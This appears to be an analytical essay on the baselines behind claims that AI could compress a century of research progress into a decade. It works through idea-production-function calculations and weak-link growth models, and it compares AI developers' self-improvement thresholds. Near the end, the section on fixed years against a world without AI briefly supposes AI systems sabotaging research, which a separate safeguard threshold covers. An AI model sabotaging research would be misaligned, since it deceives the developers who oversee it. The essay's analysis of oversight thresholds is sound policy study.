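The calculations below use the idea production function with the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom and colleagues. λ, which allows for duplicated research, is 3/4, and β, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, is 2.4. Research effort is set to 1 today and grows by 4% a year, which supports TFP growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. All rates compound continuously, so growth of 4% a year gives a 55-fold rise over a century, compared with 50-fold if it compounded once a year.

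### Three meanings of "per researcher"

A forecaster could mean that each researcher keeps achieving as much as a researcher does today. Today's workforce would then raise TFP 3.5-fold in a century (1.25% a year for 100 years), and a workforce ten times as large would do it in ten years. This reading ignores everything that makes research productivity fall. In the equation, ten times as many researchers make progress only 5.6 times as fast at first, because they partly duplicate one another's work, and they slow down as discoveries accumulate. After ten years they have raised TFP 1.5-fold, which is 33 years of progress at the usual rate. The reading becomes absurd if the workforce also keeps growing by 4% a year, because TFP growth would then reach 68% a year by the end of the century.

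The baseline could instead be what a constant number of researchers would achieve in a century while ideas keep getting harder to find. With S fixed, the equation has an exact solution:

TFP after t years = (1 + β · g · t)^(1/β)

If today's TFP is 1 and today's growth rate g is 1.25% a year, TFP after 100 years is (1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × 100)^(1/2.4) = 4^(1/2.4), or about 1.8. By then it is growing by only 0.3% a year.

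A third possibility is to measure research effort and ask how soon AI could supply as much of it as the past century did. Bloom and colleagues found that effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between the 1930s and the 2000s. If it grew at that rate throughout the past century, the workforce a century ago was about a 74th of today's, and the century's total effort was (1 − e^(−4.3)) ÷ 0.043, or about 23 years of work at today's staffing. A workforce ten times the size of today's would match that in 2.3 years.

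Repeating the past century's amount of research would now produce much less progress. TFP more than tripled over that century, but if today's workforce did the same amount of research over 23 years, TFP would rise by about 24%. If ten times as many people did it in 2.3 years, duplication would cut the gain to about 15%. An AI developer could truthfully announce a century of research in that time even though productivity had risen very little.

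The total also depends on which century the forecaster counts. If effort keeps growing by 4% a year, the next century will contain about 1,340 years of work at today's staffing, 58 times as much as the past century.

### How fast people would progress without AI

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's century, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, which gives the 3.5-fold rise in TFP but requires 55 times as many researchers by the end. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, according to Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), so a 55-fold increase would mean about 550 million, equal to one in every 15 people alive today.

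Jones gives reasons to expect a slower path. He splits the 2% yearly growth in American GDP per person since the 1950s into its sources. Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points, and a rise in the share of people working added 0.2. TFP contributed the other 1.3. Of that, 0.7 came from a rising share of the population doing research and 0.3 from better use of talent, partly because women and Black Americans faced fewer barriers. Only the remaining 0.3 came from growth in the number of workers.

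None of the other sources can grow for ever, because people can't spend more than their whole lives in education and no country can employ more than all of its workers in research. Once these gains run out, only the 0.3% a year remains. Jones describes the accounting as back-of-the-envelope, and he had to assume how strongly research effort raises TFP to divide the credit between population and the research share. But he assumed that TFP grows a third as fast as the number of researchers in the long run, which is close to the 0.31 implied by the values used here (0.75 ÷ 2.4).

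Growth in research employment has already slowed in the United States, and Jones reports a similar slowdown across OECD countries, from 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8% between 2003 and 2018. When China and Russia are included, growth slowed only from 3.2% a year before 2003 to 3.0% after. He is unsure how much weight to give Chinese research, since some of it helps China catch up and does not extend the frontier.

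The table applies several growth rates to the next hundred years. The 2.1% is the American rate for 2003–18 in Jones's figures, and the 1% is his assumption for labour force growth.

| Yearly growth in researchers | Researchers after a century (today = 1) | Rise in TFP over the century | TFP growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 55 | 3.5-fold | 1.25% a year |
| 2.1% | 8.2 | 2.4-fold | 0.7% a year |
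| 1% | 2.7 | 2.0-fold | 0.5% a year |
| 0% | 1 | 1.8-fold | 0.3% a year |
| −1% | 0.37 | 1.6-fold | 0.2% a year |

If growth in the number of researchers slowed to 1% a year tomorrow, TFP growth would eventually settle at 0.3%. With these values, Jones's formula for how long such a change takes implies that TFP growth would get halfway there in about 30 years. The last row shows the case Jones calls an "Empty Planet", in which the number of researchers falls by 1% a year and TFP never reaches twice today's level. Fertility in the rich countries as a group is already too low to keep their populations stable.

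Jones also sees ways to avoid the slowdown. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and many talented people there have never had the chance to do research. He estimates that growth could be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year higher for a century if the number of researchers worldwide rose three- to sevenfold as these countries grew richer. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and according to a study he cites, removing the barriers they face could raise growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year. So 4% growth in effective researchers for several more decades is possible, but a forecaster who treats it as the default for a century is assuming large social changes.

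### The research effort behind a tenfold pace

Suppose technology has reached some level A, and S* is the number of researchers the normal path would have at that level. They produce the normal growth rate g. To run ten times faster at the same level, the economy needs a number S such that

α · S^λ · A^(−β) = 10 · α · (S*)^λ · A^(−β)

A and α cancel, leaving S/S* = 10^(1/λ), which is 21.5 when λ is 3/4. Running ten times faster therefore always takes 21.5 times as many researchers as the normal path would have at the same level of technology. The multiple exceeds ten only because of duplication. Fishing out raises S*, because the normal path needs more researchers as technology advances, but it doesn't change the multiple.

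If the number of researchers would have stayed constant without AI, S* is constant too, and a workforce 21.5 times today's achieves the century's full 1.8-fold gain in ten years. If their number would have grown by 4% a year, S* rises from 1 to 54.6 over the decade, so the fast path needs 21.5 times today's effort at the start and about 1,180 times (21.5 × 54.6) by the end.

A forecaster who counts a century at some other rate has to rescale the pace. Fitting a century of 0.6% annual growth into a decade takes growth of 6% a year, which is 4.8 times today's assumed 1.25%. Starting at that pace takes 4.8^(4/3), or about 8, times today's effort. By the end of the decade TFP is 1.8 times higher, and keeping the same pace takes a further 1.8^(β/λ), or about 6.8, times as much effort, which brings it to 55 times today's. For a century at 2%, the same steps give 40 times today's effort at the start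 and about 24,000 times at the end.

| Century to compress into ten years | Rise in TFP | Effort at the start (today = 1) | Effort at the end | Constant effort that gives the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant researchers | 1.8-fold | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Researchers growing 1% a year | 2.0-fold | 21.5 | 59 | 37 |
| Researchers growing 2.1% a year | 2.4-fold | 21.5 | 176 | 70 |
| Researchers growing 4% a year | 3.5-fold | 21.5 | 1,180 | 254 |
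| Counted at 0.6% a year | 1.8-fold | 8 | 55 | 24 |
| Counted at 2% a year | 7.4-fold | 40 | 24,000 | 3,000 |

Every row describes "a century in a decade", but the final requirement ranges from 21.5 to 24,000 depending on the baseline. Small differences in the yearly rate matter this much because of fishing out. A 7.4-fold rise in technology reaches roughly twice the level of a 3.5-fold rise, and with β/λ at 3.2, each doubling of technology multiplies the effort needed by about nine.

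The last column shows that final effort can be lower than 1,180 times today's, which is the level needed if progress runs at exactly ten times the normal pace in every year of the decade. A workforce that jumps to 254 times today's and stays there also produces a 3.5-fold rise, with most of the gains coming early. If effort starts at today's level and grows by a steady percentage, it has to grow by about 120% a year and end about 2,700 times higher, because the early years contribute little.

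These patterns also require different amounts of research. The normal century takes 1,340 years of work at today's staffing. A steady tenfold pace takes about 2,900, growth from today's level takes about 3,500, and the sudden jump takes about 2,500. Compressing the century roughly doubles the research it needs, and all the extra work is duplication.

### Why 620 and 1,000 both appear

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that research effort must rise by a factor of 600 or more to compress a century into a decade, and later use a factor of roughly 1,000. The calculation in their footnote starts with the jump to 21.5, then assumes effort grows by 40% a year, ten times the normal 4%, for ten years. Since 1.4^10 is about 28.9, the total increase is 21.5 × 28.9, or about 620.

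With annual compounding, 40% growth for ten years multiplies the workforce by 28.9, while 4% growth for a hundred years multiplies it by 50.5. The normal path would reach 28.9 times the original workforce after about 86 years, so the footnote's calculation falls about 14 years short of a century. Multiplying 21.5 by 50.5 gives about 1,090, and using continuous compounding instead gives 1,180.

The figure of 1,000 matches their other estimate, that effort would have to double every year, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. They checked that growth rate numerically and found it about right. In continuous time, ten yearly doublings from today's level produce about 81 years of progress, not 100. Solving the equation in yearly steps, with each year's growth in effort counted from the start of that year, gives about 93. The choice of method also affects their main projection, in which AI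 research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years. They report a TFP level about 50 times higher, or more than 300 years of progress. Yearly steps reproduce this, while the continuous solution gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years. Neither correction changes their conclusion, because the projected effort rises ten-million-fold and the equation requires a rise of a few thousand-fold.

The value of λ matters more than these details. If AI researchers did not duplicate one another's work, λ would be 1, and the multiple for a tenfold pace would fall from 21.5 to 10. MacAskill and Moorhouse think λ may be closer to 1 for AI, because they accept Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that about half of the apparent duplication is really the declining ability of recruits. If λ were 1/2, near the lowest value they consider plausible, the multiple would be 100. For the century with 4% growth in researchers,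 the final effort would be 550 times today's if λ were 1 and 5,500 times if λ were 1/2. β does not affect these figures as long as the normal path needs a 55-fold rise in researchers.

### Laboratories that do not multiply

The equation treats research effort as one quantity, so an AI system that only thinks counts the same as a scientist with a laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version that separates cognitive work from physical work and equipment. They give cognitive work a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of American R&D spending. If physical work and equipment stay fixed, the initial tenfold jump requires about 80 times today's cognitive effort (10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75))), which is 3.7 times as much as the original equation requires.

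They consider only that jump and its effect on steady growth, but the gap widens over the decade. The effort needed at the end becomes 1,180^(1/0.7), or about 24,000, instead of 1,180. Their allowance for physical limits multiplies 1,000 by ten, and the resulting 10,000 is less than half of what is needed. If laboratories and technicians grew by 4% a year during the decade, the required effort would fall only to about 20,000.

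Even so, a ten-million-fold rise in cognitive effort would cover it many times over. This version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly defend this assumption. They expect researchers to spend the equivalent of millions of years of work on designing the most informative experiments, to replace some experiments with simulations, and later to build robots that run the rest. Each of these would get more out of a laboratory, but none would shorten a drug trial that follows patients for three years.

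To allow for work that has to happen in sequence, they also consider a version suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. They calibrate this version so that a small increase in researchers has the same effect today as in the original equation, and they leave out fishing out. Ten million times the effort raises yearly growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, about 13 times today's rate. Growing ten times as fast as today takes about 160,000 times today's effort, compared with 21.5 times in the original version.

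They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this version, especially with fishing out restored. With the logarithmic version, β at 2.4 and today's growth at 1.25%, a steady rise to ten million times today's effort brings only about 38 years of progress in the decade. The projected abundance of AI labour therefore does not settle whether a century of progress would fit in a decade. Economists have never observed multiples anywhere near this large, and two equations that give similar results for small changes in staffing can differ by centuries of progress at this scale.

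*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI developers need computing power to run experiments and data to train on, so slow growth in either could hold back software progress even when AI systems do all the research.

### Weak links

Economists have recently built models around these bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Making some tasks infinitely productive raises output only until the other tasks limit it. The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3. At a σ of 1 or more, infinite output of a single task would make total output infinite, and the 0.7 version above corresponds to a σ of exactly 1.

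They calculate the gain from performing a set of tasks with infinite productivity as

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is those tasks' share of total costs. Cognitive work that a person could do on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of American GDP, and automating all of it in this way would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

If research followed the same formula, with cognitive work making up 70% of its costs, we could calculate the most that unlimited AI thinking could achieve with today's laboratories.

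| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Largest possible rise in research effort | Resulting pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7-fold | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 2.5 times |
| 0.72 | 22-fold | 10 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

On this calculation, a tenfold pace is out of reach unless σ is at least about 0.72 or physical research expands as well. With σ at 0.5, the initial jump would need about 6.5 times as many laboratories and technicians, rising to about 350 times as many by the end of the decade. Fort and colleagues cite work by Growiec and colleagues and by Ekerdt which suggests that research labour and equipment are complements, which would put σ for research below 1. σ probably varies a great deal between fields, since mathematicians need almost no equipment and particle physicists can do little without an accelerator.

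Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In another, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes in that version become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Fitting a century of 2% growth into a decade takes growth of about 20% a year, so even the faster version would not reach that pace until after 2040.

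The numbers are provisional. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given a month after the draft appeared, Jones (2026) put growth in the faster version at 13% in 2040. The historical estimates behind the simulations come from asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines performed in each period, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, the yearly advantage of machines over people in American business drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The simulations can show how weak links slow an acceleration, but they do not establish its date.

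Critics mostly accept the mechanism and dispute how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ matters only while the remaining tasks need human workers, and expects general-purpose robots to do those tasks by about 2030. He forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. His case depends almost entirely on robots arriving by about 2030, which he supports mainly by assuming that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the models of Jones and others with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones holds that growth will accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The disagreement is therefore largely about the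 speed of automation, and a forecaster could accept the weak-link model and still expect a decade of fast growth that begins late.

### Whether these baselines can be used

The main argument for the per-researcher rate is that it shows how much research a speed-up would take. The path without AI is the only baseline that isolates AI's contribution, because it subtracts the progress that would have happened anyway and allows for a slowdown that past averages would miss.

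Nobody can observe the path without AI once AI systems do a large share of research. Forecasters who agree about every statistic can therefore differ on how many years of progress a gain represents, depending on what they assume about hiring and population. Suppose TFP doubled in the first ten years after AI caught up with human researchers. That would be 55 years of progress if the number of researchers would have grown by 4% a year without AI, 97 years if it would have grown by 1%, and 143 years if it would have stayed constant.

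The parameters λ and β are also uncertain where they matter most, because economists estimate them from decades in which research effort grew slowly and steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring the return to research outside such conditions as future work. A speaker on Epoch After Hours, a podcast from the research institute Epoch AI, defends the standard equation as reasonable for many purposes but thinks it could mislead in either direction. That seems right, since the equation would be too optimistic if weak links hold back progress and too pessimistic if AI researchers share knowledge better than people do.

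AI makes researchers hard to count, so the per-researcher rate is harder to observe than the records of progress and spending suggest. Economists estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a graduate's wage. If a company spends an extra $10 billion on computing power for AI systems and the wage is $100,000, this method adds 100,000 effective researchers, however much or little the systems discover. Counting AI systems directly is no better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that standard models let enough weak researchers replace an excellent one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work it does on those tasks per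 unit of computing power. A thousandfold increase in work per unit of computing power could leave research almost unchanged if the share of tasks stayed low, and a requirement of "1,180 times today's effort" does not distinguish between the two.

A forecaster can reduce some of these problems by publishing the path without AI before the fast period begins, along with the assumed growth in researchers and the values of λ and β. Later observers could then compare actual TFP with a fixed path, though they could never check whether that path was right. The forecaster would have to publish both a low and a high case, because on present evidence TFP could plausibly rise anywhere from 1.8-fold to 3.5-fold in a century without AI.

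## The baselines that published claims and thresholds use

Few people who predict that AI will speed up progress publish an advance forecast of progress without AI. Most give a multiple, and readers have to work out which pace it multiplies. AI developers face the same problem when they set thresholds for extra safeguards, where the choice of baseline determines whether the safeguards apply.

### Three centuries in one paper

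MacAskill and Moorhouse use the twentieth-century rate in their replay of 1925–2025 and in their definition of the coming century. Their model instead uses a path without AI, in which the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and TFP by 1.25%. In a footnote about research that has to happen in sequence, they take normal TFP growth to be 1.5%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give no TFP figure for the replay, so the first row of the table uses Bergeaud's US average for the past century. The last two columns convert two possible results into years of progress. The 50-fold rise is MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

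| Version of the century | TFP growth per year | Rise over a century | A 4-fold rise counts as | A 50-fold rise counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 1925–2025 | 1.6% | 4.9-fold | 87 years | 246 years |
| Model | 1.25% | 3.5-fold | 112 years | 315 years |
| Footnote on sequential research | 1.5% | 4.4-fold | 93 years | 263 years |

The projection exceeds a century by a wide margin under every version of the definition, so the inconsistency does not change the paper's main conclusion. It would matter for a smaller acceleration. If TFP quadrupled in the decade, that would count as a century of progress in the model but not under the definition the paper gives first, because the model's century equals only about 78 years of progress at the replay's pace.

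Part of the gap comes from rounding the growth in research effort down from 4.3% to 4% a year. At 4.3%, the equation gives TFP growth of 1.34% a year and a 3.8-fold rise over a century. Education explains more of it, because Bergeaud's figure includes the gains from schooling.

The definition and the model would also diverge if human research slowed. People without AI would then fall short of the last century's pace, so a century of progress at that pace would be more than the progress AI was replacing.

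Another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's multiples depends on how they compare growth rates. They estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, or at least 600 times faster than human research effort. The 600 comes from dividing AI effort's annual growth of 2,400% by human effort's 4%. AI effort doubles about every 2.6 months and human effort about every 17.7 years, so comparing doubling times gives a ratio of 82. Continuously compounded rates, which economists usually compare, give the same result. Both 600 and 82 support the argument that AI would soon dominate total research effort, but 600 is a poor guide to how much faster anything would happen.

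### What biologists would have done

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei calls his prediction for biology and medicine the "compressed 21st century". The central passage, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), concerns the progress that human biologists "would have achieved", so the baseline is progress without AI. He also describes the result as all the progress that people would have made in the whole century.

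Amodei's ranges, 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, allow a speed-up of 5 times (50 years in 10) to 20 times (100 years in 5). Scoring the prediction also requires a measure of progress. The highest national life expectancy for women has risen by 2.4 years per decade, so 50 to 100 years of progress would add 12 to 24 years. About 47 new drugs arrive each year in the United States, so on that measure the same progress would be 2,350 to 4,700 drugs. Both calculations assume that biologists would have kept up the recent pace, although drugs per researcher have fallen since 1970. In the passage, Amodei does not say whether the number of biologists keeps growing. On the economy-wide equation, a constant workforce takes a century to make the progress that a workforce growing by 4% a year makes in 46 years, so the assumption about workforce growth could change the prediction by a factor of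 two.

Biologists already use AI, which makes "human biologists" hard to define. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. Those figures imply nearly two million people working full-time on protein structures, about a fifth of the world's researchers, so the estimate is hard to believe. Even if it were right, it would show 80 years of progress on only one task. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AlphaFold mostly outputs the final structure and does not explain how the protein folds or determine all its biological properties.

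A path without AI could begin before or after AlphaFold. If it begins after, biologists keep AlphaFold and only later systems count towards the speed-up.

### Asking experts about "an order of magnitude"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked AI researchers to judge the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not (41–60%) to be broadly correct. A separate question concerned high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of its arrival and an 80% chance within thirty.

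The wording gives no reference rate. A respondent who thinks of American TFP since 2005 would take "ten times faster" to mean growth of 6% a year, while one who thinks of the past century would take it to mean 16%. The most natural baseline is probably the pace just before the feedback loop starts, which nobody knows yet. If AI had already tripled TFP growth from 1.25% to 3.75% by then, a further tenfold acceleration would raise it to 37.5%, and a century of progress at 1.25% a year would take less than four years.

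The medians have barely changed since 2016, which Grace and colleagues describe as remarkable stability. But stable medians show stable opinions only if respondents in each round multiplied the same baseline pace. Respondents who multiplied the current pace may have given the same answer as earlier respondents while predicting faster progress.

### Thresholds for research on AI itself

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A post criticising the framework, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, quotes the highest self-improvement threshold, which OpenAI calls Critical. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that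 equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of that shorter time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace has to continue for several months.

The baseline is therefore the recent rate, measured over a single year. Six months at five times that pace would bring two and a half years of progress before the threshold took effect, which is one reason the post calls the threshold too permissive. The post also objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and gives no way to compare releases. These criticisms are fair, because a fixed baseline year is useful only if someone can say how much progress happened in it, and the company that names the models decides how large a generation is.

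OpenAI may already be replacing this wording. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic has changed its baseline more than once. In 2025 it set a threshold at a year in which the effective training compute of the world's most capable model rose by as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. In February 2026 it shortened this to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic's notes on the policy, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is the lower bar, because with the usual allowance for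 duplicated work, doubling the pace takes about 2.5 times the output per researcher. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of capability improvement as its measure.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, lists two ways to cross the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the pace of progress could double relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

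Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so that effective compute rises 9-fold. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold rise (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. The rise needed to double the pace therefore depends heavily on how much progress a normal year is assumed to bring. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute rises more than 10-fold a year, or more than 30-fold including improvements made after the main training run. Doubling the pace would take a rise of more than 100-fold in a year under the first estimate and more than 900-fold under the second.

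The table classifies the statements covered so far.

| Statement | Multiple | Pace it multiplies | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, replay | 10 | Progress in 1925–2025 | Twentieth-century rate |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, model | 10 | 1.25% a year, with researchers growing by 4% | Path without AI |
| Amodei | 5 to 20 | What biologists would achieve in 50–100 years | Path without AI |
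| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | More than 10 | None given | Left to the respondent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5 | Time per model generation in 2024 | Recent rate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 2 | Average of 2018–2024 | Recent rate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2 | The expected rate and the fastest earlier rate, whichever is higher | Path without AI and recent rate |

Whether OpenAI's fivefold threshold is much more permissive than Anthropic's twofold one depends on their baselines. If the fastest extended progress before AI began to help was, hypothetically, twice the 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold would be four times the 2024 pace, compared with five for OpenAI's.

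### Fixed years against a world without AI

Comparing progress with fixed years and comparing it with the path without AI can give opposite answers, because AI is only one of the things that change. The table shows three invented later years for a hypothetical developer whose effective compute rose tenfold a year during the reference period. Each tenfold rise counts as one step.

| Year | Steps without AI's help | Actual steps | Compared with the reference period | Compared with no AI |
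|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid hiring and spending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |
| Computing power stops growing quickly | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 times | 2.5 times |
| AI systems do much of the research | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |

A threshold that used only fixed years as its baseline would be crossed in the first year, when AI contributed little. Developers have been growing fast enough for this to be a practical problem. If research became no harder, a company that tripled its staff would progress about 2.3 times as fast without any AI.

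A threshold that used only the path without AI would be crossed in the second year, even though nobody outside the company would notice a change of pace. A year like that is plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the supply of power, probably well within a decade. After that, AI research may be all that keeps progress at its old speed.

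Anthropic's current threshold is crossed only in the third year, because the pace has to double on both comparisons. In its July changes, the company explicitly considered the second year and decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, because the trend might then continue without accelerating. That is consistent with a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. But a company in the second year would owe more than half of its progress to AI systems, and safeguards against those systems sabotaging research would matter then too. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold, and its test for replacing all research staff could also apply. It concedes that the acceleration threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

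### How much of a speed-up is due to AI

AI-attributable acceleration is the actual pace of research divided by the pace the same people, with the same computers, would have reached without AI. Some forecasters call this ratio a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a week of research with AI achieves what would have taken three weeks without it. Developers can observe the actual pace, but they have to estimate the pace without AI.

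Estimates usually start from how much AI the staff use. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" of AI effort for every workday of human labour. This measures effort, so converting it into a speed-up requires assuming how much human work an agent-workday is worth. If it is worth a full human day, total effort is 4.1 times what it would be without AI, and progress is about 2.9 times as fast after allowing for duplicated work. If it is worth half a day, progress is about twice as fast, and if it is worth a tenth, 1.2 times as fast. All three speed-ups assume that experiments don't have to wait for computing power.

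In the same announcement, reported by Fortune, OpenAI also said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher, which could set its own questions, by March 2028. Both goals describe what a system can do, so neither implies a particular pace.

Asking researchers directly is no more reliable, as the doubtful fourfold estimate by Anthropic's staff suggests. A company could instead withhold AI tools from randomly chosen teams and compare their results with those of other teams. This would understate AI's contribution, because the teams without AI would still benefit from discoveries their colleagues made with it.

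Deliberate delays distort measurements of pace in the other direction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. OpenAI's 2025 threshold counts calendar time, with four weeks per generation as its example, so a six-week delay could by itself keep a company below the threshold, however fast its AI systems could work. Safeguards also use computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer that wanted to know what its systems could do without these limits would have to add back the lost time and computing power.

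### Research productivity in AI software

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance about threefold a year. Dividing that rate by the number of researchers, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, would show whether research productivity in AI is falling. Forecasters are more interested in how much software improves when the research behind it doubles.

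In the idea production function, doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β). Technology rises by 24% with the values used for the whole economy (λ = 3/4, β = 2.4) and 32-fold with the values Bloom and colleagues found for chips (λ = 1, β = 0.2). MacAskill and Moorhouse report that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance or efficiency in various kinds of software, which puts software between the two, or possibly above chips.

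Twofold is the critical value because AI researchers run on the software they improve. If they make it twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. If doubling the research then more than doubles efficiency again, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Otherwise the process fades. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, which achieves only a 1.5-fold gain. If each percentage gain were half the one before, performance would level off at a little under five times its starting level.

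Research productivity can therefore fall in AI while progress accelerates. A return above twofold means that β is smaller than λ, but β can still be above zero. If it is, each researcher improves the software by a smaller percentage as the software gets better, but the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would produce accelerating progress. They see a lot of room for this because, on some measures, language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, a gap of nearly 17 doublings. But the estimates of returns come from periods when people did the research and their computers also improved, so some of the gain credited to research may have come from better hardware. The objection *Estimating Idea Production* raised about chips, that the additional researchers may have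 contributed little, also applies here. An independent check would need a period in which research effort in AI changed sharply while computing power did not.

The size of the return also affects whether the developers' thresholds would ever apply. If the process fades, a company could more than double its pace for a few months and then fall back. OpenAI's requirement of several months and Anthropic's requirement that further acceleration look likely would both exclude such a burst. If the burst raised efficiency fivefold, though, it could still leave the company with far more capable models.

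### Limits on capability instead of pace

A threshold based on what a model can do needs no reference years, so nobody would have to agree on how fast AI progressed in 2024. The post criticising OpenAI's threshold proposes stopping when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, has passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR would need tasks that take a person two months, though, and those are slow and expensive to build.

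OpenAI has since moved in this direction. According to InfoCom, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Hours earlier, Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of development. A law that limits capability has to define a scale rather than the baseline that a limit on pace requires.

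OpenAI proposes tracking progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other tests. It published its own models' scores to encourage a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If most of a year's improvement came from better reasoning, the published curve would flatten while the models kept improving.
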